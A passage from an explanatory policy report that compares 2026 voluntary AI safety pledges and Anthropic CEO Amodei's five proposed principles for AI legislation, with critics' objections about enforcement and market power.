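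The repository could be the most useful part, because it would let outsiders compare companies, which even full access to one company did not allow. But nobody has said who will enforce the promises. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA thinks the call lacks enforcement power. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to the call's contents but that it would never work without regulators to follow up. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta have not signed.

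The Dumfries House Principles are the most general of the three. King Charles III hosted AI executives at his Scottish house in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published ten principles on 4 December. Leading AI firms agreed to them, according to LBC's *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King*. The document offers values and limits and is not meant to prescribe a system of regulation (ABC Color, *Carlos III reúne a líderes de la IA al publicarse diez principios*, 2026).

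| | White House accord | Paris call | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Nvidia and OpenAI attended the launch |
| Governments | United States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway | Officials helped to draft it |
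| Main promise | Internal controls and audits | Disclosure, independent evaluation and shutdown mechanisms | Ten values, including rigorous tests of dangerous capabilities |
| Who checks | An auditor or evaluator working with each company | Independent experts, with no named enforcer | Nobody named |
| Jobs | No commitment | No commitment | AI should expand "fulfilling work" |
| Market power | No commitment | No commitment | Only general wording on power and fair shares |

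Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies in all three columns, while Meta and xAI appear only in the first. The two companies that made the most promises already had some of the more detailed frameworks, although joint pledges are supposed to reach companies without them.

Of the three, only the Dumfries House Principles mention work. Gulf News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil 10 principles* quotes their aim of work that "contributes to human dignity". The principles also call for AI's benefits and burdens to be shared fairly, and for individuals, companies and states to be accountable for their power. But they include no measure of good work or fair shares, so a company could claim to support them while it keeps selling software that replaces junior staff.

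Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) comes closest to addressing market power when it calls for AI that is "widely available to all", but a monopolist could meet that aim by selling to everyone.

The pledges may still lead to firmer rules. Gulf News reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants world leaders to ratify a global AI agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. The Seoul commitments similarly preceded laws, although they didn't guarantee them.

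### Amodei's five principles for a law

Amodei runs Anthropic, the company with the best-known framework, but argues that frameworks are not enough. Until 2026 Anthropic mostly asked governments for transparency laws. The Decoder reports that Amodei changed his position in June of that year, after Anthropic's Mythos model showed how much damage a frontier model could do to cybersecurity. He called for compulsory third-party tests and a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, much as American aviation authorities can ground aircraft.

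The detailed proposal Anthropic published with that essay would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test could cover a frontier company with little revenue, which California's law can leave out.

In his essay of 30 November, quoted by thezvi, Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He proposed five principles for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* and InfoCom describe what the principles would require.

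| Principle | In law | At Anthropic so far |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Before internal training and use as well as release | Has begun assessing internal training and use |
| Testing and auditing | By government agencies or licensed third parties | Voluntary tests |
| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access | Evaluators have begun work |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps build its successors | A 14-day trial |
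| Pacing | Power to block training or use when capabilities outrun safeguards | A voluntary training delay |

Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. He also wants it to supplement existing liability, because he thinks neither regulation nor lawsuits would be enough alone.

The waiting period shows why a company might want a law to bind it. If Anthropic waited three months and its rivals didn't, they could use their newest models to catch up. Anthropic would lose less than three months of progress, though, because its researchers could keep using the older models. Suppose a new model makes research 20% faster. Work that takes 90 days with the old model would take 75 with the new one, so the wait would set the company back 15 days. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the wait would set it back 45 days. The rule would therefore slow companies most when AI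 was improving itself fastest, which is when Amodei most wants time for safety work to catch up.

The same arithmetic weakens the case for waiting only 14 days. If the gain from each new model is modest, Anthropic could probably tolerate a longer wait without a law, since it has already accepted a six-week delay in training.

The five principles cover neither jobs nor market power. Anthropic published a separate framework on job losses in June and said it was prepared to support it with significant funding, but Amodei's proposed safety law would leave both issues to other laws.

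OpenAI has also asked for federal rules. It published a blueprint on 2 June, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines provision by provision. It has since proposed limits on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Common Dreams considers Amodei's plan more detailed and more explicit about limits than the proposals from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. The two companies that have gone furthest with voluntary rules both want Congress to act, which makes it harder for a government to cite their frameworks as a reason to do nothing.

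### Objections to the proposals

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's ideas have met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Some opponents think regulation would slow the United States down and help China, and others suspect that Anthropic wants to burden its competitors. Amodei replies that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Whether he is right depends on how large the lead is and whether export controls can preserve it.

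Others think Amodei asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, and Casar responded to the essay that "blog posts are nice" but laws are better. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. thezvi points out that this is an argument against a pause by one country or company, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone.

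thezvi supports most of the five principles but doubts that they would bind an unwilling company. A developer could satisfy a duty to assess risks by writing a document that looked thorough and revealed little, and he cites Anthropic's separate framework for California as a warning. Developers also test their models before release already, so a duty to test would change little unless someone could act on a bad result. Even the embedded evaluators, he writes, seem not to have received the full employee-like access that companies promised, because companies want to protect their intellectual property.

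Amodei's own proposals partly address this, since an agency that could block a model could act on a bad test result. Deciding what counts as a bad result is harder. If Congress left that to each developer, the agency would be enforcing the company's own standard. To set the standard itself, the agency would need staff who understood the models well enough, and Congress would have to fund many more of them than CAISI's present budget allows.
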